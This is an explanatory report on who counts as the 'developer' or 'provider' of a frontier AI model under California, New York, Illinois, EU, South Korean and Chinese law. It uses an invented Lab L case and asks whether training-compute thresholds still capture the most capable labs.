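# Who counts as the developer of a frontier AI model: corporate form, control, spending and capability

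## Who takes part in making a frontier model, and why does the law need to pick among them?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time. Many US legal texts count a model as a frontier model if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). Legislators in the United States and the European Union have begun to place duties on the "developers" of such models. In ordinary speech a developer is whoever makes a model, but in a statute the word covers only the person the definition names. It is not obvious who that should be, because a frontier model seldom has a single maker. One company runs the training, while another may own part of that company, own the chips, or alter the finished model and sell it under a new name.

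### From raw data to a product

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly each unit in a network of simple calculating units affects the next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model, so a copy of the weights is, for most purposes, a copy of the model.

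The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. Workers first gather and clean the data. In pretraining, the model then learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the company that trains the model depends on its investors or parent company for money. It also depends on a compute supplier, unless it owns enough chips, and on a research team that knows how to set up a training run and recover one that fails partway through.

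Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Much of it is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or abilities. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the trainers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the American lab Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall that post-training once took about 1% of a model's training compute, and cite industry observers who put it at 10 to 20% by mid-2025. If a different company does the post-training, it now has a stronger claim to be a maker of the model than it once would have had.

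Distillation is a cheaper way to acquire abilities. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so that the student takes on some of what the teacher can do. Researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. The teacher's makers may have no part in making the student and may not know that it exists.

Before release, the developer usually combines the model with other software, such as a chat window and filters for harmful requests. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that contains it. A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. A host, either the company itself or a cloud business, then runs the model and can see what people do with it. Or the company can publish the weights for anyone to download. Such a model has open weights, and anyone with suitable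 hardware can become its host. They can also become a downstream modifier, someone who alters a model that another party trained.

Several of these parties helped make Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's researchers compared existing base models and chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model of about a trillion weights from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. They continued its pretraining on a large body of data, most of it code, and then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks in close imitations of real Cursor sessions. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement and confirmed the connection after users spotted references to it. A Cursor vice-president then said that about a quarter of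 the compute behind the final model came from the base, which would mean that Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's. Moonshot said in a public reply, which Willison (2026) reproduces, that Cursor had worked with Kimi K2.5 on a platform hosted by another company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial partnership.

Cursor turned to SpaceX for its later models, explaining that a shortage of compute had held back its training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that in April 2026 SpaceX obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their joint work. So Moonshot trained the base model, Cursor reworked it, Fireworks hosted it, and SpaceX became the compute supplier for later models and a possible owner of Cursor. A lawyer could argue that the developer of Composer 2 is Moonshot, Cursor, or both, and a regulator relying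 on the launch announcement would have known of only one of them.

### Why somebody has to be named

Regulation is normally based on the assumption that the regulated party can foresee and address the risks of its activity. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that AI supply chains undermine this assumption. The company that trains a model knows its weaknesses but not what customers will do with it. The businesses that adapt the model to a particular purpose know that purpose but are often smaller and less skilled. The final user best understands the situation in which the model is used but may not know about faults from earlier in the chain. Trade secrecy prevents some of this knowledge from being shared. Other risks arise only when components from different suppliers interact, so nobody knows about them beforehand.

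The problem is harder with general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that the maker and buyer of a system built for one task can usually work out together what might go wrong. But several specialised firms stand between the maker of a general-purpose model and any eventual harm.

The software industry's record suggests that the law should not leave the parties to sort out responsibility by contract. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that software suppliers have in some settings shifted the management of risk onto end-users, who lacked the practical control to manage it. Some safeguards also belong at one place in the chain. For example, stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable when done once, in the model, than when every business that builds on it has to attempt the same repair. The EU's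 AI Act accordingly divides its duties among the provider of a model (roughly, the party that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name), the provider of a system and the deployer. Reed and colleagues go further and hold that no single party can fairly carry the whole burden, but a legislator who accepts their view still has to specify which party owes what.

The parties may owe a few kinds of duty. A safety framework is a document in which a company describes how it will test for and manage risks as its models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, mostly voluntarily. Incident reporting means telling an authority about harms or malfunctions after release. In an audit, outsiders check the company's claims. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from simple disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to supervision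 as close as that of nuclear power plants.

These duties call for different powers, so the party best placed to perform one may be unable to perform another. Only someone who can change or halt a training run can keep a safety framework's promises about training. To report incidents, a company needs some view of how people use the model, which a host has but a publisher of open weights often lacks. An auditor needs access to the model and its training records.

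### What sets off the duties, and on whom they fall

It is easy to confuse a law's trigger with its responsible party. The trigger is the fact that makes the law's duties apply, such as an amount of training compute, a level of spending or a test result. The responsible party is the person or company that must then carry out those duties. Suppose two laws share a trigger of 10^26 operations, but one binds whoever ran the training and the other binds whoever sells the model under its own name. They cover the same models but may bind different companies. For a model with Composer 2's history, the first law would reach Moonshot, Cursor or both, depending on how it counted the operations, while the second would reach Cursor.

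A law's trigger can be a property of a model even when most of its duties have little to do with that model. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would rather regulate organisations than models, describe a possible statute that would apply to any company with at least one model above 10^26 operations. It would govern the company's risky activities in general, including how it vets staff and protects its technical secrets.

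Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give the fullest classification of triggers in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024. They describe the basic design problem as deciding "which entities must comply with which obligations". The usual tool is a threshold, a rule that applies more scrutiny when some quantity exceeds a fixed value. They distinguish four kinds of threshold, each with precedents outside AI.

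| Threshold based on | Example for AI | Precedent | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US safety rules excuse firms with ten or fewer workers from keeping certain injury logs | At any time, from company records |
| Cost | Training compute, or its price | US clean-air rules require permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry | As an estimate, before training |
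| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million | After training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU law adds duties for online platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release |

The last column matters because a company that learns only after release that a law covers it cannot go back and handle its training data differently. Bommasani and colleagues also consider whether people agree on how to measure a quantity, and whether outsiders can check it. An outside tester can repeat a test of a model, but confirming a figure for training compute requires monitoring the machines. The researchers warn that a rule may achieve little if companies alone decide whether it covers them, and cite New York's experience with an earlier AI rule.

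Their default advice is to match the threshold to the law's purpose, using headcount or revenue if the aim is to spare start-ups and test results if the aim is to prevent misuse. This is sensible, but it covers only what should trigger the law. They discuss who should be responsible only in a footnote, where they add that legislators may want to treat the original developer differently from a company that later modifies the model.

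A capability trigger depends on what a model can do when tested, while a resource trigger depends on what an organisation spends or earns. Writers on AI policy also apply the word "capability" to organisations. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns tasks to whichever party has the information, capability or opportunity to act, where "capability" refers to a company's means, not a model's skill. In this sense, a lab is capable if it has the people, chips, data and money to build a frontier model, whether or not it has built one.

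A company can have capability in one of these senses without the other. A small firm that distils a strong model may end up with a very capable model of its own, but it relied on the original and lacks the capability to make a frontier model from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot by itself push the state of the art forward. A rich company that has just hired a leading research team has the means to build a frontier model but does not yet have one for a regulator to test.

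### Lab L, model M and investor I

An invented case lets us compare definitions on the same facts. Lab L trains a general-purpose model, M, with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a fifth more than the usual American threshold of 10^26. This is a large run even for late 2026. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays Anthropic's disclosure that most of the models the company released that year used no more than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning. L earned $200 million last year. Over the past 36 months it spent $1.5 billion on AI development, an average of $500 million a year. Investor I owns 30% of L, supplies the compute on which L trains, and earns many billions a year from its own business.

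These facts give conflicting answers. M's training compute meets a trigger of 10^26 operations, regardless of who is responsible for M. L's revenue alone falls below a trigger of, say, $400 million a year, but L and I together exceed it many times over. Whether a regulator may combine their revenues will often depend on whether I is an affiliate of L, meaning that one controls the other or a third party controls both. A 30% holding is not a majority, but an investor that can also switch off the machines has more power over L than its shareholding shows.

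Four arrangements are harder to fit to the definitions. In a partnership, L and I stay roughly as they are, each contributing something the other lacks, and neither fully controls M. In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company recruits L's key staff and licenses its technology without buying L. L still exists and still counts as the company that trained M, but it may have nobody left who could build M's successor. If L publishes M with open weights, strangers can run and alter it on their own machines, and L cannot recall it. In a fine-tuning chain, one company trains M further and sells the result to another, which does the same. If each of two companies in turn added compute in the proportion that Cursor reported for Composer 2, L's original run would account for one-sixteenth of the total.

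## Whom do current laws name as the developer?

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier-model law that binds whoever trains the model, while the EU's AI Act binds whoever puts it on the market. The two approaches identify the same company when a lab trains a model and sells it under its own name. They differ when someone else orders or sells the model, or when the lab keeps it for its own use.

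### California binds the person who trains

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the act defines a "frontier developer" as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". It uses the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, but also requires a frontier model to be a "foundation model", which is trained on broad data, has general-purpose output and can be adapted to many different tasks. The act therefore doesn't cover a model that only forecasts the weather, however much compute was used to train it.

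The words "has trained" cover the company that ran the training. They carry no time limit, so a company that trained one frontier model and then went back to smaller ones remains a frontier developer. "Initiated the training of" adds a company that has started a run but not finished it. The definition also counts the compute that the developer "intends to use", so Lab L would become a frontier developer on the first day of a run planned at 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the definition counted only compute already used, L could complete five-sixths of the run before the law applied, because M would not be a frontier model until the running total passed 10^26.

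The act does not define "initiated", so it is unclear who counts as the developer of a commissioned model. Suppose investor I pays L to train a model to the investor's specifications. L has trained the model, but the investor could also have initiated the training by ordering it. The word more naturally covers whoever launches the run. Still, nothing in the definition limits a model to one frontier developer, so a regulator could argue that both companies qualify. That argument would be much harder to make if the investor only supplied money and chips for a run that L had planned.

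A second tier depends on revenue. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, lists the increase from $100 million in an earlier draft among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. L, with revenue of $200 million a year, would have exceeded the earlier threshold on its own. It exceeds the enacted threshold only if I, or another company with enough revenue, is its affiliate, which depends on who controls L.

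The heavier duties fall only on the upper tier. According to the National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, with details such as the release date and intended uses. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only large frontier developers must write and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

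California cannot easily adjust these definitions as the technology changes. An earlier draft of the act would have let the state's attorney general redefine which developers it covered. In the final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and makes recommendations, but only the legislature can adopt them.

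### New York dropped a test based on spending

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a quite different definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes with legislators. She signed the amending act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

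The version passed in 2025, recorded in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to a "large developer", meaning a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost. That cost was the price of the final training run at average published US cloud prices on the day training began, regardless of what the developer actually paid, so L could not have avoided coverage by getting cheap chips from I.

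The formula made the law's coverage depend on the price of computing. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour (round figures, chosen for illustration), M's run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would take 3 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 83 million chip-hours, and cost about $167 million. If a newer chip performed twice as many useful operations per second for the same rent, the cost would fall to about $83 million and M would no longer be a frontier model, even though its abilities would be the same.

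Two other provisions covered arrangements that the amended law no longer mentions. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, a twentieth of the usual figure. And if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the recipient became the large developer in its place, even if it had trained nothing.

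The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced all of this with definitions that follow California's almost word for word. A frontier developer is again a person who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training, and a large one has revenues above $500 million with its affiliates. The bill dropped both the distillation rule and the transfer rule. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that a company is not a frontier developer if it only uses, licenses or hosts other developers' models, or builds applications on them. That follows from the text, since such a company has not trained a frontier model or initiated its training.

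The firm also describes the law as applying to developers that make their models available in New York. The law's text is broader, covering models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in the state, so it would still apply to a lab in Manhattan that never released its model.

New York also defines "person", which California's list of definitions does not. The term includes ordinary companies, joint ventures and a "group of persons acting in concert". If L and I trained M together, the state could treat them as a single frontier developer without deciding which of them did the training. The definition otherwise covers only nongovernmental bodies, so a state agency that trained a frontier model would apparently not count.

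A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If the company is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years. I, which owns 30% of L, would be listed if L counted as large. Being listed would give I no duties, but the regulator would learn who is funding M. The penalty for failing to file applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that the act never defines. Read literally, this might include a cloud host, but a court would probably confine the penalty to large frontier developers, since only they have to file.

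### Illinois and the treatment of universities

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. It is now Public Act 104-0538. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

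The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, defines a developer slightly differently from the other two states' laws, on which it is modeled. It covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, in the present tense, and omits their reference to compute that the developer intends to use. L could therefore argue, as it could not in the other two states, that it was not a frontier developer in Illinois until M's running total had passed 10^26 operations. The argument is not especially strong, because "initiates" would then cover only people who modify an existing model, since nobody else can begin to train a model that has already had 10^26 operations of training.

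| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Planned compute counts | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Governmental bodies | Not addressed in the definitions | Outside "person" | Outside "person" |
| Exemption for universities | None | For academic research at colleges in the state | None |
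| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must disclose their owners | No | Yes | Yes |

The states disagree most clearly about universities. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share a computing centre. The 2025 version exempted accredited universities anywhere. Under the amended text, Columbia could train a frontier model for research without becoming a frontier developer, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could not if its model operated in New York.

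California and Illinois have no such exemption. SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others, but a university that trained a frontier model on it would still be a frontier developer. It might well be a large one, since a major research university takes in far more than $500 million a year. In Illinois, the University of Chicago, which is private, would be covered, but the University of Illinois, a public body, could argue that it is not a nongovernmental organisation and so does not meet the law's definition of a "person". This matters little in practice for now, because few universities could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, but it would matter if computing got cheap enough.

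In both New York and Illinois, the general civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. They go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As a small developer, L on its own would still have to report a critical safety incident in either state, but neither act sets a civil penalty if it fails to do so.

Congress may displace all three laws. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft takes most of its definitions from the states but counts a company as a frontier developer, large or not, only if its revenues exceed $50 million. L would still qualify, but a new lab with rich backers and no customers would not, even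 if it trained a larger model than M.

### The EU binds whoever places the model on the market

Article 3 of the AI Act defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, so someone who trains a model but never supplies it is not a provider. As BioDiritto notes, a company based outside the EU is a provider if it places a model on the EU market, and it generally needs an authorised representative there.

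The provider's duties then depend on the size of the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. These criteria are only indicative, and a model that just transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

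The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider may contest the presumption by showing that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

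For one common type of language model, BioDiritto relays the guidelines' rule of thumb for estimating the figure:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. For a model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, C is 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, which is the figure for M and twelve times the EU threshold. If L sold M in Europe, it would have the full set of duties for models with systemic risk despite its modest revenue, because the act has no equivalent of the "large" tier. In America it might have only the lighter duties.

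The AI Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion depends on the model's purpose, so universities are not exempt as such. A university that began to sell access to its model would be a provider.

The guidelines apply the definition to several arrangements in which more than one party could count as the provider. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so few companies will want to ignore them.

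Under the EU AI Act, a company that commissions a model from another and places it on the European market under its own name is the provider, because the definition covers a company that has a model developed. The client then owes the provider's duties instead of the company that did all the training. It would need a contract that gives it the other company's training records, or it could not write the documentation that the act requires.

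Under the guidelines, the provider of a model built by or for a consortium is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself, depending on a case-by-case assessment. Treating the coordinator as the provider gives the regulator a contact. This works less well when the coordinator is an administrative office that distributes grants and holds meetings, while one member runs the training and another owns the chips. Such a coordinator could collect documents from the members but could not stop the training run.

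The most elaborate rule concerns a model that its maker has kept off the EU market. Suppose the maker, L, sells its model, M, to an American software company, which builds it into a product for lawyers and sells the product in Germany. By default, L is the provider of the model and the software company is the provider of the system. But according to Freshfields, if L has clearly excluded use in the EU, the software company becomes the provider of M as well. L can thus shift its European duties to a customer by excluding EU use in the licence.

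The alternative, holding L responsible for a sale it had forbidden, is hard to defend. But the customer who takes over the duties is badly placed to perform them. It did not choose the training data, so it can hardly summarise them, and it may be unable to evaluate a model whose weights it has never held. The rule probably deters companies that understand it from building such a model into a product for Europe. If a company does so anyway, the Commission can fine it as the provider, but the company can do little about the model.

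A maker can also become a provider without supplying the model separately. Under Recital 97 of the act, if a company builds its own unreleased model into a system and sells the system, the model counts as placed on the market. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this a "rather hidden but significant legal fiction" and criticizes the guidelines for quoting the provision without explaining its limits. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create duties by themselves, so the point is open to challenge. A challenge seems unlikely to succeed, because a lab could then avoid every duty for its models by selling them only as part of its own chat product.

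### Enforcement in the EU since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for neglecting them. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, gained its full investigation and enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

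The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, a week before those powers began. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators hurried it through to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems before they fell due. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, the National Law Review confirms. The Omnibus also prohibits two more AI practices, concerning realistic intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, and simplifies some rules for smaller firms. None of these changes affects who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model.

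According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the AI Office alone now supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both. The rule extends to related providers, so a group cannot get a different supervisor by training the model in one subsidiary and building the product in another. If L sells a chatbot based on M, the AI Office supervises both. If an unrelated company builds the chatbot, national authorities take part in supervising it, and the AI Office still supervises M.

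### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to two kinds of "AI business operators". Development operators develop AI and provide it to others, while utilisation operators offer products or services based on AI that someone else has provided. Because development operators must provide their AI to others, the Korean definition is closer to the European one than to California's. The act also imposes special safety duties, including managing risks throughout a system's life and responding to accidents, on systems above a training compute threshold, which a government decree sets at 10^26 operations. The decree also sets conditions on how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights, so M would exceed the compute threshold but might not fall under the duties. The government has promised not to impose fines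 for at least the first year.

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, regulate services more than models. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface, and expressly exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. They set no compute threshold. The provider is responsible for the content its service produces and must use base models and data from lawful sources. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. A company that built a public chatbot on Moonshot's Kimi would be a provider under these rules even if it had trained no model, and Moonshot would be the provider of its own chatbot.

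### Training and marketing applied to lab L

The table shows whom each approach would make responsible for M, assuming all the American laws are in effect and M has some connection with each state.

| What happens to M | The three US state laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| L sells access to M everywhere under its own name | L | L |
| I orders M from L and sells it everywhere under I's name | L, and possibly I for having "initiated" the training | I |
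| L and I train and sell M together | L, I, or the two as one "person" | Usually the coordinator |
| L bans use in the EU, but a customer builds M into a product and sells it there | L | The customer |
| L uses M only in-house | L | As a rule, nobody |

An American lab cannot use a contract to change who counts as the developer, because that depends on who trained the model. In the EU, the parties have more freedom to choose the provider, and the one they choose may not be the one that understands the model best. But the EU definition also covers companies that release a model to the public without having trained it, such as company I in the second row, which might have no duties in America.

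The in-house case is the hardest, and it is plausible because a lab may get more value from a strong model by using it to write code and conduct research than by selling it. In the United States, L is a frontier developer as soon as training starts, but many of the duties apply only once it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. If L never deploys M, it need not publish a transparency report on it. L must still report critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control over the model that injures someone. A large frontier developer must also address catastrophic risks from internal use in its framework and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months. L on its own is not large, so no state would require it to assess what M might do inside the company.

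New York's original text would have treated L more strictly. It defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model, with exceptions for purposes such as development and testing. If L's compute costs exceeded $100 million, it would have needed a written safety protocol before using M in its own business. Under the amended text, L could still deploy M by accident if it gave I's engineers access for their everyday work. I would be a third party in the ordinary sense of the term, so L would have to produce a transparency report.

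Under the AI Act, L is not a provider of M so long as it keeps the model to itself. Under Recital 97, the duties do not apply to a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If L sold an insurance service in France and used M internally to decide claims, M would count as placed on the market. The outcome is less clear if L used M to produce training data for a smaller model that it sold in Europe. L could argue that its customers never interact with M, while the Commission could argue that the smaller model would not exist without M.

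It is also unclear when L must notify the Commission. The act requires a provider to do so within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 operations, which L would know before it began to train M. Yet L becomes a provider only by placing M on the market. The Commission had indicated that it would clarify how the duties apply during development, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found no significant explanation in the final guidelines. A lab that plans to sell its model in Europe would be wise to notify early, but a lab that plans to keep its model in-house has no evident reason to notify. If the second lab later decides to sell, the Commission may first learn of the model when it is ready for sale.

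## Does a training-compute threshold still find the most capable developers?

Every law described so far that singles out the most advanced models does so at least partly by training compute. Legislators use compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and by the end of 2026 that proxy had become much less reliable than when they adopted it.

### Why legislators chose compute

In the early 2020s, the surest way to make a more capable model was to train a larger one on more data. Researchers had found "scaling laws" that let developers use compute and data to forecast how well a model would predict text, and models that predicted text better were generally more useful. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that regulators could therefore roughly estimate a model's abilities before training and prepare for the risks. They could also find the companies involved,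 because large training runs needed scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, and they could leave users and smaller firms alone.

The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. The order also covered data centres that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 in under 12 days. Caputo notes that the drafters meant both figures to last only until the Secretary of Commerce set others. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois later wrote the 10^26 threshold into law.

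### Estimating the operations

The 6 in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, which gave 1.2 × 10^26 operations for M, is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to correct the weights takes about four more. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. For these, P is the number of active weights, so it may be far below a trillion for a model with a trillion weights in total.

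A developer can also estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. At the chip speed assumed earlier, L would need 40,000 chips for about 87 days to train M, and it knows these figures before it starts.

Outsiders have to guess, because labs generally keep their training compute secret. In a reply to backslashN, the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov recalls an earlier estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 series, based on about 650 billion active weights and 120 tokens of training data for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens:

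6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13 ≈ 3 × 10^26

That would have put the models at three times the American threshold. Nesov now thinks that some of them were below it.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Nesov changed the estimate because of disclosures by two Anthropic co-founders on 4 December 2026. Kaplan wrote that most of the company's frontier models had used no more than 10^26 operations, and in many cases "considerably less". Sam McCandlish made the same point on the social network X. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports him as saying that people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

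According to backslashN, McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. If it had covered only pretraining, the later stages might have pushed the totals over the threshold.

The statement does not cover every Claude model. Nesov points out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations, and probably Opus 5.5 too. For the Opus 4 series, Nesov's revised guess is 450 billion active weights and 60 training tokens per active weight, or 27 trillion tokens in total. That gives about 7.3 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the earlier estimate. A regulator who relied on outside estimates could easily have put these models on the wrong side of the 10^26 threshold.

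Kaplan attributes the recent growth in capability more to better algorithms than to larger runs. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that his article also makes a prediction: as AI research becomes more productive, a developer that put no limit on its own pace might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run. Such a developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning, but a threshold applied to each run separately would count only part of it.

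Caputo had expected the link between compute and capability to break for another reason: pretraining would run short of data and stall. This has not happened. The evaluation organisation METR found, as 机器之心 also reports, that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before. The link has weakened anyway because, at Anthropic at least, much of the improvement that used to come from larger runs now comes from better methods.

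### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If so, a developer needs only a sixth as many operations each year to reach a given level of ability. A model that at first took C₀ operations takes, after t years,

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

A level of capability that took 10^26 operations to reach therefore takes about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. Training M took slightly more than 10^26 operations, so matching it takes slightly more than these figures.

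| Time since L trained M | Operations needed to match M | Above 10^26 (US states)? | Above 10^25 (EU)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| One year | 2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Two years | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

On this estimate, another lab could match M without crossing the American threshold after only five weeks or so.

The sixfold rate is an average, and small runs may improve more slowly. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) discusses improvements that help large runs more than small ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient but a run of 10^20 only 1.1 times as efficient. If many of the gains are like this, the compute needed for a given ability will fall more slowly as runs get smaller. The very best models may also still require a lot of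 compute for now. Nesov estimates that if Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and this year's new methods are about three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 operations.

How the threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. If legislators want to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. If they want to cover the leading companies, it should track the size of those companies' training runs, which may well rise.

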